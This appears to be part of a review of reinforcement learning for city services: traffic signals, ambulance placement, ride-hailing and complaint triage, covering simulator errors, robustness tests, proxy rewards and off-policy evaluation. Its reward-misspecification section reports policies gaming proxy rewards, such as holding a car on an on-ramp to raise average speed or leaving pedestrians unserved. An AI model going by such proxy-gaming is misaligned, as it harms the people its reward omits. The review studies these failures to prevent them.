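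Dispatch simulators leave out most of the details of driving. Allen, Pearn and Monks (2021), in *Developing an OpenAI Gym-compatible framework and simulation environment*, built a simple simulator for ambulances. Emergency calls arrive at random intervals. The closest free ambulance drives to each call in a straight line at 60 km/h and takes the patient to hospital. The learned policy then picks one of 25 points where the ambulance will wait. The reward is the negative square of the response time, so a 20-minute wait is penalized four times as much as a 10-minute one.

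*Calibration* means adjusting a simulator's settings until its queues, delays and flows match measurements from the real place. Researchers often do only part of this, and Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, is unusually clear about which part. The simulated junction, on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, has a real lane layout and real hourly vehicle counts. But queues move off on green at SUMO's default rate, the turning proportions are unchecked, and every vehicle is an ordinary car whose driver never runs a red light.

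Simulator errors matter more for a learned policy than for a hand-written timing plan, because training searches for the policy that scores best in the simulator. Suppose two streets take turns at a junction and together need green 78% of the time to clear their traffic. In the simulator, each change of phase wastes 2 seconds. With 10-second greens, one street or the other has green for 10 of every 12 seconds, or 83% of the time, so the queues clear and nobody waits long. With 30-second greens the share rises to 94%, but drivers who meet a red light wait longer. A policy rewarded for low delay therefore learns to switch every 10 seconds.

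If each signal change on the real street wastes 4 seconds, because drivers start slowly or the yellow is longer, the green share with 10-second greens falls to 10/14, or 71%. That is less than the traffic needs, so queues grow for as long as the demand lasts. An engineer who had chosen 30-second greens out of habit would still have a green share of 88% and would never notice the simulator's error.

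Published studies differ on this setting. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, allow 2 seconds for yellow and all-red together, Alsaqabi allows 3 for yellow, and Pei and colleagues cite other work with 5. Simulating perfectly obedient drivers creates a similar problem. Each extra phase change gives a real driver another chance to run a red light, but in Alsaqabi's simulator it only adds delay.

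### One junction and six demand patterns

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of changed demand, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. They built a hypothetical crossroads in SUMO, where a main street with two through lanes and a left-turn lane each way meets a smaller cross street. The controller handles eight phases, one for each left turn and each through movement, in two groups called rings. As in real controllers, one phase from each ring runs at a time, and both rings must finish with the main street before either can serve the cross street. These rules permit eight pairs of phases, and an action mask removes any pair that would break the order or cut short a minimum green.

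The policy receives the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current phases have been green. Its reward is the negative of total vehicle delay. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one version on demand pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. Each pattern sets the hourly traffic for every movement.

The baseline was *actuated* control, in which detectors extend or end a green according to fixed rules. This is the prevailing practice on real roads and is usually harder to beat than a *fixed-time* plan, which does not respond to current traffic. The actuated timings were also re-optimised for each test pattern, while the learned policies had to handle new patterns unchanged. This gave the baseline an advantage, which makes the learned policy's wins stronger evidence in its favour.

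The headline result of 11–32% less delay comes from pattern A, which both versions had trained on. Delay fell by 11–14% for through traffic on the main street and by 23–32% on the cross street. Adding patterns B and C to the training changed performance on A little, but the policy took about 1,250 simulated hours to settle instead of 500.

Three further patterns, D, E and F, appeared only in testing. The distances in the table run from 0 for identical patterns to 1.

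| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from the nearest of A, B and C | Trained on A alone | Trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | More delay than actuated control for eastbound traffic | Less delay than actuated control on most movements, slightly more on two quiet left turns |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Less delay than actuated control on most movements, but not westbound through | Much the same |
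| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Variable results | Much less delay than the one-pattern version on busy movements, slightly more on two quiet left turns |

The three-pattern version did better on D partly because D was closer to the demand it had trained on. D is 0.349 away from pattern B and 0.603 away from pattern A. The study therefore supports training on varied demand, but it never tests the three-pattern version on a demand pattern further than 0.349 from its closest training pattern.

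The two left turns that did worse under pattern D each carry 60 vehicles an hour. Kwesiga and colleagues explain that a reward based on total delay may give less priority to movements with so little traffic. The extra delay is slight, but it falls on the same few drivers whenever that pattern recurs, and an average over the whole junction would hide it.

Total demand in the simulations ranged from 0.5 to 1.05 times the junction's capacity. Below that range, minimum green times set most of the signal timing. Well above it, both controllers run most phases to their maximum and behave much like a fixed-time plan. This range is sensible for showing differences between controllers, but it leaves out the severe overload that an evacuation would cause.

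The simulator is uncalibrated, and the junction has no right turns. The policy always receives correct vehicle counts, and Kwesiga and colleagues leave faulty sensors to future work. They say that omitting right turns loses no generality, which may be true for delay but is doubtful for safety, because turning cars cross the path of pedestrians. Neither the policy's inputs nor its reward includes pedestrians.

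### Surges, crashes and failed detectors

A learned policy's apparent gain can depend heavily on the baseline. Over a simulated weekday, Alsaqabi's learned policy averaged 27 seconds of delay per vehicle, which was 46% less than the 51 seconds under a fixed-time plan and 34% less than the 42 seconds under a controller described as actuated. The saving over ordinary actuated control may be smaller than 34%, because ordinary actuated control can end a green when the traffic runs out. The simple controller tested here set each green in proportion to the queue, from 15 seconds up to 60 for a queue of 50 cars. The learned policy also kept greens near the 15-second minimum in light traffic, which an engineer could do with a night-time plan.

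The policy mostly kept its lead over the actuated rule when demand changed. It saved 26% against that rule with 15% less traffic than in training, and 37% with 15% more. A version trained on weekdays saved 25% on a Friday and 34% on a Saturday, the weekend in Kuwait. Weekend peaks are lower, however, so in that respect conditions were easier than in training.

In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) tested harsher events by blocking lanes at random in five simulated networks, from three signals in Cologne to 21 in Ingolstadt. In the simulations, drivers slow to about 8 km/h near a blockage, and some learn of it from the radio, a road sign or a phone and take another route. The researchers had no data on who finds out and who diverts, so they assumed those settings.

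The study compared four learned methods with fixed-time plans and with simple rules, such as a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching cars. None of the baselines used actuated control. With incidents in the larger Ingolstadt network, trips averaged 263 seconds under the best learned method and 309 under the fixed-time plan. In the three-signal Cologne corridor, trips were shorter under the fixed-time plan, at 117 seconds against 127 with incidents and 76 against 88 without. On an artificial grid, the greedy rule beat all four learned methods during incidents. The reported figures make the learned methods look better than they should, because they come from each method's best run of consecutive training episodes.

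HEP Journals' *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026) describes a study in which Xiang and colleagues simulated lost road capacity. They cut the capacity of selected roads by 25%, 50% or 75% in two benchmark networks, Sioux Falls and Anaheim, and let travellers change route and departure time from one modelled day to the next. After a severe cut at five-way junctions, the cumulative loss of performance under the learned controller was 67% smaller than under fixed-time control, but only 24% smaller than under equi-saturation, a rule that keeps the approaches equally close to capacity. This study has no actuated baseline either. The controller's reward measures the loss from a disruption, so it was trained for the kind of event it faced in the test.

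Detector failures need a different test because they affect the data about traffic, not the traffic itself. Nguyen and colleagues report that *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated such failures at a single junction, and that it made the controller more resilient by using historical patterns and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also describe a later controller that switches to a fixed cycle when its data become unreliable.

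*MDRC* (2026) comes closer to street conditions. It blanked out channels in recordings from real roadside sensors and ran a separate test with a commercial signal controller whose own safety limits stayed active. Its method helps a system recover only after something else has detected the fault, so it would not help with the swapped detector cables described earlier, which produced normal-looking counts.

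A policy may also face a junction it has never controlled. Alsaqabi cites work by Shi and colleagues on transfer to unfamiliar road layouts. Nguyen and colleagues report that Shi's controllers handled volatile traffic in models of Luxembourg and Manhattan better than other learned controllers. This comparison does not show whether Shi's controllers would outperform an actuated signal.

### Searching for dangerous demand

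Pei and colleagues used a second learning program to look for difficult traffic. They first trained four kinds of controller on eleven demand patterns in turn, on a grid of 25 signals and a model of 30 signals in Monaco. The patterns included flows along corridors, along diagonals, and into and out of the centre. Even controllers trained on all eleven handled some badly. On the grid, the controller trained with PPO, a common learning method, had an average queue of 95 vehicles across the patterns and 250 in the worst one.

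The second program then chose a new mix of patterns every ten minutes to cause as much waiting as possible, while the controllers continued to learn. The PPO controller's worst queue fell from 250 to 34. The worst queue on the grid fell by only 18–27% for the other three kinds of controller.

The retrained controllers were compared only with their earlier versions, not with fixed-time or actuated control, so they might still perform worse than an ordinary signal. Retraining also more than doubled the controllers' total training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training and not from the difficult traffic, especially for PPO, whose average queue fell almost as steeply as its worst queue. A fairer comparison would give the original controllers the same amount of extra training on the usual traffic patterns.

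In *Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) search for demand patterns that make crashes more likely. They measure a pattern's risk by multiplying its estimated crash severity in the simulator by how often it occurs, based on more than 11 years of traffic counts. For example, a pattern with a severity of 10 that occurs in one hour out of 1,000 contributes 0.01 to the expected risk. A milder pattern with a severity of 2 that occurs in one hour out of 20 contributes 0.1, ten times as much.

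Retraining on failures from the search consistently lowered the expected risk, with a slight to modest loss of traffic efficiency. It also worked better than retraining that ignored the dangerous patterns. This is the most direct attempt among these studies to test signals for physical harm, but it still uses a surrogate for harm, computed from simulated traffic rather than real crashes. Weighting by past frequency keeps the search away from absurd cases, but it would also give little or no weight to traffic that has never occurred, such as the flows after a bridge closes for the first time.

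### Where ambulances wait

Ambulance researchers usually have the nearest free ambulance answer each call and use the learned policy only to position the idle ones. Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* that emergency services typically have to dispatch this way because the calls are so urgent.

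Sending the nearest ambulance can leave a district with none for its next patient. But the rule also limits the harm a bad learned policy can do, because no patient waits for a distant ambulance while a nearer one is idle. It can't prevent harm when the policy leaves every ambulance too far away.

In the Nashville study, one part of the policy divides 26 ambulances among five to seven regions, and another assigns them to waiting places within each region. The researchers trained the policy on 50 simulated sequences of calls, each covering 11 days and about 1,900 calls, and tested it on ten more. Compared with the previous best method, the policy shortened average response times by 5 seconds with five regions and 13 seconds with seven, or roughly 2–5% of the average of about 4.8 minutes. With six regions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance for two of the three fleet sizes.

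The gain in decision speed is much larger. The learned policy takes 0.22 seconds per decision, while the previous method, which searches through simulated futures, takes about three minutes. During those minutes, a district that has just lost its ambulance may stay uncovered. The learned policy also gave shorter response times than a fixed assignment of ambulances to stations, which is close to what services do in practice.

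Sivagnanam and colleagues also report a gain of about 10 seconds over the search method in Seattle. That test used only road collisions from the city's records, about 27 a day for some 25 ambulances, so it is weak evidence of performance in a full emergency service.

Neither city's results include a test of changed call patterns. All the Nashville sequences come from the same historical distribution, so the test calls resemble the training calls. The researchers did distort the policy's estimates of travel times and call rates by up to about 20%, and response times barely changed. Under the theory section's classification, this is a change in observation, because the policy had worse information but the calls still came from the usual places at the usual rates. An ice storm would change where calls come from and how often, and would also slow the ambulances.

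The policy within each region has a discount factor of 0.5, which gives it a planning horizon of about two decisions. By the value-error bound, this leaves little time for errors to accumulate. That is a reason for some optimism about moderate changes in demand, but the policy still needs to be tested under them.

In the older ambulance simulator, Allen and colleagues also tested their policies only on the call patterns used in training, and they compared the policies only with random placement. They found that performance declined when training went on too long, so they saved the best version for testing.

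### Whether varied training is enough

Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that training a signal policy on diverse demand makes it robust. Their results support this for new demand that resembles some of the training demand. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, the 2019 single-junction study also found that a policy withstood sudden surges as long as its training had included them.

The evidence on incidents is less encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues report that policies trained on normal traffic often handled incidents better than policies trained on incidents. They suggest that the incident-trained policies had overfitted to the particular blockages in their training instead of learning to deal with blockages in general. Their published numbers look more mixed. Applying their degradation scores to the travel times from training gives shorter trips for the incident-trained policy in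 about ten of the fifteen combinations of method and network, though training on incidents still made trips longer in about a third of them.

Another difficulty is that the same people usually choose both the training and the test demand. Alsaqabi varied traffic by 15%, and Kwesiga and colleagues went no higher than just above capacity. Every pattern on Pei and colleagues' grid carries roughly 3,000 vehicles an hour, as does any mix of the patterns, so their search can move traffic around the grid but can't produce a surge in the total. A policy could pass all three tests and still fail if traffic doubled.

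Giving a search program more freedom helps only up to a point, because it may produce traffic that would never occur in a real city. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey that covers tests of automated vehicles, describes the central challenge of such searches as balancing the need to expose failures with the need to keep scenarios plausible.

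Testers could draw days at random from a city's records. If a policy passes on 60 such days, its true failure rate could still be almost one day in twenty, and even that estimate holds only while future days resemble recorded ones. It would also help to have a separate team choose the demand after training, and to repeat the test in a simulator with different driver behaviour. A policy that learned to exploit unrealistically quick phase changes would probably do much worse in a simulator where each change took 4 seconds.

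## Simulation: rewards that omit some people or costs

A policy can handle every surge in demand and still treat some people badly because its reward omits them. Simulators are well suited to finding this problem because they let researchers calculate a score that is unavailable on real streets. Researchers train a policy on a *proxy reward*, such as average speed, and then score it on a *true reward*, their own formula for what the service should achieve.

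### The blocked on-ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of the problem, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks. In one task, traffic merges onto a highway, and the program drives a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. The true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration, and one proxy replaced commute time with average speed.

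A proxy reward based on average speed can favour stopping a car, even though its passengers never arrive. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 slow to 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, and the average across all 21 is 23.8. In the experiment, small neural networks let the automated cars merge, but larger ones learned to hold them on the ramp. The true reward dropped sharply at the network size where this change occurred.

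The epidemic task simulated a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the program raised, lowered or kept the current level of social-distancing rules, on a scale of five levels. The proxy reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost, which the true reward included. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness might cause unrest.

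Five of the nine proxy rewards lowered the true reward, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly as the networks grew. The remaining four proxies, including one that underweighted health in the epidemic simulation, did not lower it. An imperfect reward is therefore not always harmful, but a successful trial with a small network is poor evidence of how a larger network trained on the same reward will perform.

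The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the harmful cases, so checking that they usually agree isn't enough to prevent harm. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their choices with a trusted policy's. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

### Staying close to existing practice

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why a reward that correlates well with the intended goal can still mislead. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, and people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Training pushes the policy into those rare situations, where the correlation no longer holds. The paper proposes penalizing the policy for reaching situations that an existing *base policy* seldom reaches.

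In the traffic task, the base policy imitated human driving and had a true score of −2.28 (in thousands). A policy trained on average speed alone scored −57.38, and one trained on the true reward scored −0.93. With the best penalty, the score was −1.15, which represents 84% of the possible improvement from the base policy to the policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic task, the equivalent figure was only 21%. Both percentages are higher than a city should expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best type and strength of penalty, and a city could not do that.

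Like the pessimistic methods in the theory section, this penalty also tends to preserve existing neglect.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train policies against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This improved worst-case scores on the same tasks, but engineers have to guess the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. One version of the method assumes that engineers can list everything that might matter. It lost much of its advantage when the true reward included something missing from the list. A group of people that the engineers forgot would be missing in the same way.

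### Who waits at a junction

Most learned signal policies use a reward based on vehicles. A *queue* reward penalises the number of waiting cars. A *delay* reward penalises the time travellers lose compared with driving at the speed limit. A *pressure* reward penalises the imbalance between the cars approaching a junction and those on the roads beyond it, so that the policy avoids sending traffic into a full street.

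In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) tested 30 rewards on a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, but did not test pressure. They calibrated the junction's traffic demand with three and a half months of sensor data. For each reward, they trained ten copies of the policy, kept the best, and ran it 100 times, with each run simulating half an hour of traffic. The table gives average waits in seconds.

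| Reward or baseline | Vehicles, normal demand | Pedestrians, normal demand | Vehicles, oversaturated | Pedestrians, oversaturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 7.9 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 7.8 | 41.1 | 28.8 | 228.5 |
| Waiting time, 95% weight on pedestrians | 8.3 | 19.0 | 31.0 | 20.1 |
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 | 849.5 | 14.4 | 849.5 |
| Delay, 95% weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 47.3 |
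| Throughput, equal weights | 18.7 | 23.6 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Ordinary actuated control | 10.6 | 38.4 | 38.1 | 56.3 |

Under the delay reward, drivers had the shortest waits in the table and pedestrians almost never got to cross. If pedestrians arrive evenly over half an hour and none crosses, their average wait by the end is 900 seconds. The pedestrians' average of 849.5 seconds is close to that, and it would presumably have been higher in a longer run.

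This reward did include pedestrians, with the same weight as vehicles. As in the theory section's pedestrian-weight example, equal weights were not enough. Raising the pedestrian weight to 95% cut pedestrians' wait to 26 seconds and added 1.5 seconds of delay per vehicle. But giving pedestrians more weight does not reliably shorten their wait. With the throughput reward, raising their weight from 50% to 95% increased their average wait from 24 to 101 seconds.

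Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton prefer rewards based on average speed, followed closely by those based on queues, partly because neither needs tuned weights. Their evidence for speed in oversaturated traffic is a little weaker than it looks, because the figures for one speed reward are identical to those for actuated control in normal traffic, probably through a copying error. Another speed reward still did slightly better than queues in oversaturated traffic, at 17.9 seconds for vehicles and 15.0 for pedestrians.

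Studies disagree on whether pressure or queue length is the better reward. *LightSim* (2026) trained policies on several rewards and scored them all on queues. Training on the pressure reward gave a score of −16,762, better than the −25,099 from training on the queue reward itself. *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2022) compared travel times and found queue rewards slightly better for one kind of network and significantly better for another.

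Neither reward reflects how waiting time is divided among drivers. A car on a side street counts the same at any moment whether it has waited five seconds or five minutes, so one driver's 100-second wait adds as much to the queue total as twenty drivers' five-second waits. A policy can therefore score well by keeping a busy main road moving while a few side-street drivers wait a long time.

Other rewards also rank differently in different simulators. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), rewarding the change in waiting time gave the lowest average wait, 4.4 seconds, while rewarding low waiting time directly gave 320 seconds. But *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020), a vehicle-only comparison, ranked rewards based on changes in waiting or delay among the worst. A city would need to test a reward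 on its own junctions, even if the reward measures the right outcome.

Long waits on quiet roads can be reduced without adding much delay overall, at least in small tests. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a controller to spread waiting more evenly over a junction's eight lanes, and the average wait rose by only 1.5%. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) added an adjustable fairness term and judged its policies by their longest waits on a main road with steady traffic and a side road with bursts of traffic. Its fair controller had the best overall result across the two roads. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) provides a useful measure for such tests, the longest period during which any approach has an average wait above 60 seconds.

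### Eight signals on a campus road

Few studies include pedestrians in the reward. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 papers on learned control of several junctions and found only two whose rewards considered road users other than vehicles. Their own reward, tested in simulations of Melbourne, penalises the number of delayed people, so a bus with 40 passengers counts 40 times as much as a lone driver or pedestrian.

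Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a 750-metre road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. A single policy controlled a junction and seven crosswalks between junctions. They based the simulated traffic, about 2,200 pedestrians and 200 vehicles an hour, on campus Wi-Fi logs and 21 minutes of video.

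For each group, the reward multiplies the number waiting by the longest current wait. It then applies an exponential function, so the penalty rises steeply as the longest wait grows. This gives a single pedestrian who has waited a long time more weight than a reward based on queue length would. The policy can choose only signal settings without conflicting greens.

| Demand | Group | Fixed-time signals | No signals at the seven crosswalks | Learned policy |
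|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded level | Pedestrians | 5.9 s | 2.1 s | 2.1 s |
| Recorded level | Vehicles | 31.3 s | 20.7 s | 20.8 s |
| Twice that level | Pedestrians | 6.0 s | 2.2 s | 2.0 s |
| Twice that level | Vehicles | 42.6 s | 25.9 s | 20.5 s |

Both groups waited less than under fixed-time signals at 0.5 to 2.75 times the recorded demand, although training had covered only 1 to 2.25 times. Most crosswalks on the real road have no signals. Compared with that arrangement, the policy saved almost no time at recorded demand. Its main benefit was removing conflicts over who goes first, of which the simulator counted an average of 28 without signals at 2.5 times the recorded demand.

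The study doesn't isolate the effect of counting pedestrians, because it has no policy trained on vehicles alone. It also has no actuated baseline, so part of the gain may come simply from responding to traffic.

A more serious concern is that the simulated pedestrians move at a jogging pace, which the paper lists as 2.78 metres per second. The fixed-time plan follows standard guidance based on 1.07 metres per second, a speed at which the 32-foot crossing takes 9 seconds instead of 3.5. The fixed plan allows 16 seconds for each pedestrian phase, while the learned policy can switch after a single 10-second step, and it changed signals more than five times as often. The reward includes time spent waiting to cross but not whether a slow walker has time to finish. A guard that enforces a minimum crossing time would address this, but would probably give up some of the saved time.

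*DeCoR* (2026) uses a similar reward and similar data to choose the layout of the crosswalks as well as the signal timings.

### Building complaints in New York

In public services, the people a reward omits may also be missing from the data. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) studied how New York City's Department of Buildings sorts complaints about boilers, heating, scaffolding and other hazards. They cite research showing that some neighbourhoods report the same kind of problem three times faster than others, and that neighbourhoods with higher incomes and a larger share of white residents tend to report faster.

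Aldridge and colleagues tested their policies on past records and in simulation, but did not deploy them. They call the results "decision-support prototypes" and recommend that staff still make the final decisions. Their policies for sorting housing complaints failed on held-out data from 2020.

The learned policies decide whether to escalate, inspect, batch or defer a complaint. Their reward combines four terms:

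$$r = \alpha_1 r_{\text{speed}} - \alpha_2 r_{\text{cost}} + \alpha_3 r_{\text{equity}} + \alpha_4 r_{\text{retention}}$$

The weights add up to 1, and the last term rewards keeping homes in use. The equity term compares richer and poorer areas:

$$r_{\text{equity}} = -\left|\frac{n_{\text{high}}}{N_{\text{high}}} - \frac{n_{\text{low}}}{N_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of complaints that the policy correctly escalates and $N$ is the estimated number of incidents. If the policy escalates 20 of 100 incidents in richer areas and 10 of 100 in poorer ones, the term is −0.1. The term is zero whether the policy escalates 20 in both or only 10 in both, so the other terms have to discourage it from closing the gap by serving richer areas worse.

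The proposed estimate of $N$ appears to correct in the wrong direction, inflating need where people report most readily. It divides the number of complaints by the share that are not duplicates. Suppose two areas each file 100 complaints, with 50 duplicates in the first and 10 in the second. The first has reported 50 separate incidents and the second 90, yet the formula estimates 200 for the first and 111 for the second. The paper lists this correction as future work, so it is unclear whether the results include it.

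The audit found that, under the department's current rules, complaints from the poorest fifth of areas are correctly escalated less often than those from the richest fifth, even at equal severity. Complaints from areas with more Black and Hispanic residents are also correctly escalated less often. A learned policy with the equity term came close to parity across income groups, but throughput fell by about 4–7%. An office that sorts 1,000 complaints a day would sort 40 to 70 fewer.

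This evidence is encouraging but limited. The paper gives no table of rates by group and claims near-parity only for income, not race. The comparison policy lacked the equity term but also used a different learning method, so the term may not explain the whole difference.

The learned policies did not always beat the existing rules either. On elevator complaints, the department's current method scored −413,777 and the best learned policy −431,596. On boilers, one policy caught 98.7% of defects, but 78% of the cases it escalated had none. Its reward penalized a missed defect 26 times as heavily as a wasted inspection. At that ratio, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect exceeds one in 27, or about 3.7%, and about 8% of boiler records show a defect. A department with a fixed number of inspectors could hardly follow such a policy, because every wasted visit delays another.

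### Drivers' earnings and passengers' waits

A ride-hailing policy that maximises total income can leave a whole district waiting while adding little income. Suppose ten cars are free. Ten passengers in the centre will pay 12 each, and three on the outskirts will pay 10 each. Sending every car to the centre earns 120, while serving the outskirts first earns 114. The fairer choice reduces income by 5% and leaves three passengers in the centre waiting instead.

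*RideSkill* (2026) raised a fairness setting from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of results among simulated drivers, using fleets of 800 to 1,200 vehicles in the early evening. When idle cars stayed where they were, raising the setting narrowed the gap between vehicles without significantly reducing overall performance. It helped less when the policy also moved idle cars towards busy areas, because those cars usually belonged to lower-earning drivers and moving them had already narrowed the gap.

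That remedy may be unfair to some passengers. Moving cars to busy areas raises the earnings of idle drivers, but it takes cars away from quiet districts, where the next passenger may wait longer.

*HCRide* (2025) therefore rewards both efficiency and equal waiting times for passengers, with drivers' preferences as a constraint. On two datasets, it improved efficiency by 2.0% and fairness between regions by 5.3% compared with other methods. These comparisons don't measure how much efficiency *HCRide* gives up for fairness, which would require running the same method with the fairness part switched off, as *RideSkill* did.

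### Asking the people affected

A fairness term or constraint helps only the groups that its designers include. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. Residents might notice affected groups or costs that engineers miss.

Consulting tenant organisations in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn led Aldridge and colleagues to add the term for keeping homes in use. They do not report how the policies would have performed without this term, so the benefits and drawbacks of the consultation are unknown.

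*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes a method that could let people correct a reward without writing formulas. A person compares an outcome from the learned policy with one from a trusted policy, and the program adjusts the reward to fit these comparisons. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the trusted one in all the tasks, including the blocked on-ramp, but in traffic the method's lead over other methods was not statistically significant.

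However, a computer generated the answers from the true reward with some random noise, because collecting enough judgements from human experts would have cost too much. The simulated answers therefore all reflected the same preferences. Real drivers, tenants and shopkeepers would often disagree, so the method would need a rule for combining their answers.

### Wrong rewards and disputed priorities

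Hardly anyone would defend the blocked on-ramp. The engineers wanted short journeys but chose a poor measure of them. The same goes for the delay reward in Manchester. Compared with the queue reward, it saved each driver 1.5 seconds but added more than 13 minutes to each pedestrian's journey. Showing the results to whoever wrote the reward should be enough to get such errors fixed.

The epidemic task is more debatable. The supposedly bad policy kept both illness and average restrictions low, and a public-health official might well prefer it. It counts as a failure only because the true reward includes political cost and weights it as heavily as infections. That weight is a political judgement that the simulator cannot test.

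Two studies of a third task, insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients, made opposite choices about which reward was the true one. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who struggles to pay, so they treated the patient's costs as the true reward and health risk as the flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues later treated health as the true reward and cost as the flawed proxy.

Cities face similar choices once they have fixed the obvious errors. In oversaturated traffic at the Manchester junction, each driver waited 5 seconds longer under one of the speed rewards than under the queue reward, while each pedestrian waited 2.4 seconds less. DoorDash similarly weighs fast delivery against efficient use of couriers. Simulation can estimate how each option affects each group, but someone still has to decide whose time matters more. Aldridge and colleagues recommend that a city publish its reward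 weights as statements of policy and open them to democratic review.

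## Recorded data: judging a policy before it acts

A city that already runs a dispatch or placement service has records of decisions about real people, so it does not have to rely on simulated ones. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate how a new policy would have performed, even though the recorded decisions came from a different policy. This is difficult because each record shows only the outcome of the choice that was made.

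### Reweighting recorded outcomes

The most direct method is *importance sampling*. It keeps the records in which the old policy did what the new one would do, and gives more weight to those in which the old policy made a choice it seldom made.

Suppose a dispatcher made 100 decisions in quiet hours and 100 in busy hours, and sent drivers to zone B in 50 of the quiet decisions and 10 of the busy ones. Trips to zone B earned 8 in quiet hours and 16 in busy hours. A new policy would always choose zone B. The plain average of the 60 recorded trips is 9.3, which underestimates the new policy's average earnings because most of those trips took place in quiet hours. The dispatcher chose zone B with probability 0.5 in quiet hours and 0.1 in busy hours, so each quiet trip gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each busy trip 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is then (50 × 2 × 8 + 10 × 10 × 16)/200 = 12, the correct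 average of 8 and 16.

When decisions follow one another, the weights multiply. For $N$ recorded sequences of $T$ decisions each, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)G_i$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $G_i$ is the total reward of sequence $i$. If the new policy is deterministic, each numerator is 1 where the policy chooses the recorded action and 0 where it doesn't. As *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) notes, only the records that agree with the policy count in that case.

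Because the weights multiply with each decision, long sequences are nearly useless. An action that the old policy took 5% of the time, and that the new policy always takes, has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and about 50 of every 1,000 records match the new policy. For two such decisions in a row, the weight is 400 and two or three sequences in 1,000 match. For ten in a row, the weight is $20^{10}$, and only about one sequence in 10 trillion matches. The formula is still right on average across repeated data sets, but a real data set would almost certainly contain no match and give an estimate of zero. A single match would make the estimate far too high. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes, but with only one match the estimate equals that one outcome.

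*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting records by how often each policy reaches a situation, regardless of the sequence that led there. If the new policy would leave drivers free in zone A at 6 p.m. twice as often as the old one, records of that situation count double. This avoids the long product of probability ratios, but analysts have to estimate how often the new policy would reach each situation, relative to the old one, without having seen it run.

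### Predicting the missing outcomes

A *model-based* estimate uses a model instead of weights. Analysts fit the model to the records, use it to predict the outcome of each choice the new policy would make, and average the predictions. The estimate is steadier than a weighted one, but its accuracy depends entirely on the model, and a policy chosen for its high predictions will tend to make choices whose outcomes the model overestimates.

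A common defence is to judge the policy with a second model trained on separate records. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that this can fail even when both models are accurate on past data. For example, suppose refugees can settle in town A or town B, and those who speak the local language poorly are 20 percentage points less likely to find work in either. If nearly all the records come from town B, the data barely distinguish a general disadvantage from one specific to that town. A standard fitting method then attributes 10 points to each, and the model wrongly predicts that moving these people to town A would raise their employment by 10 points. A second model fitted to fresh records would divide the disadvantage in the same way and appear to confirm the gain.

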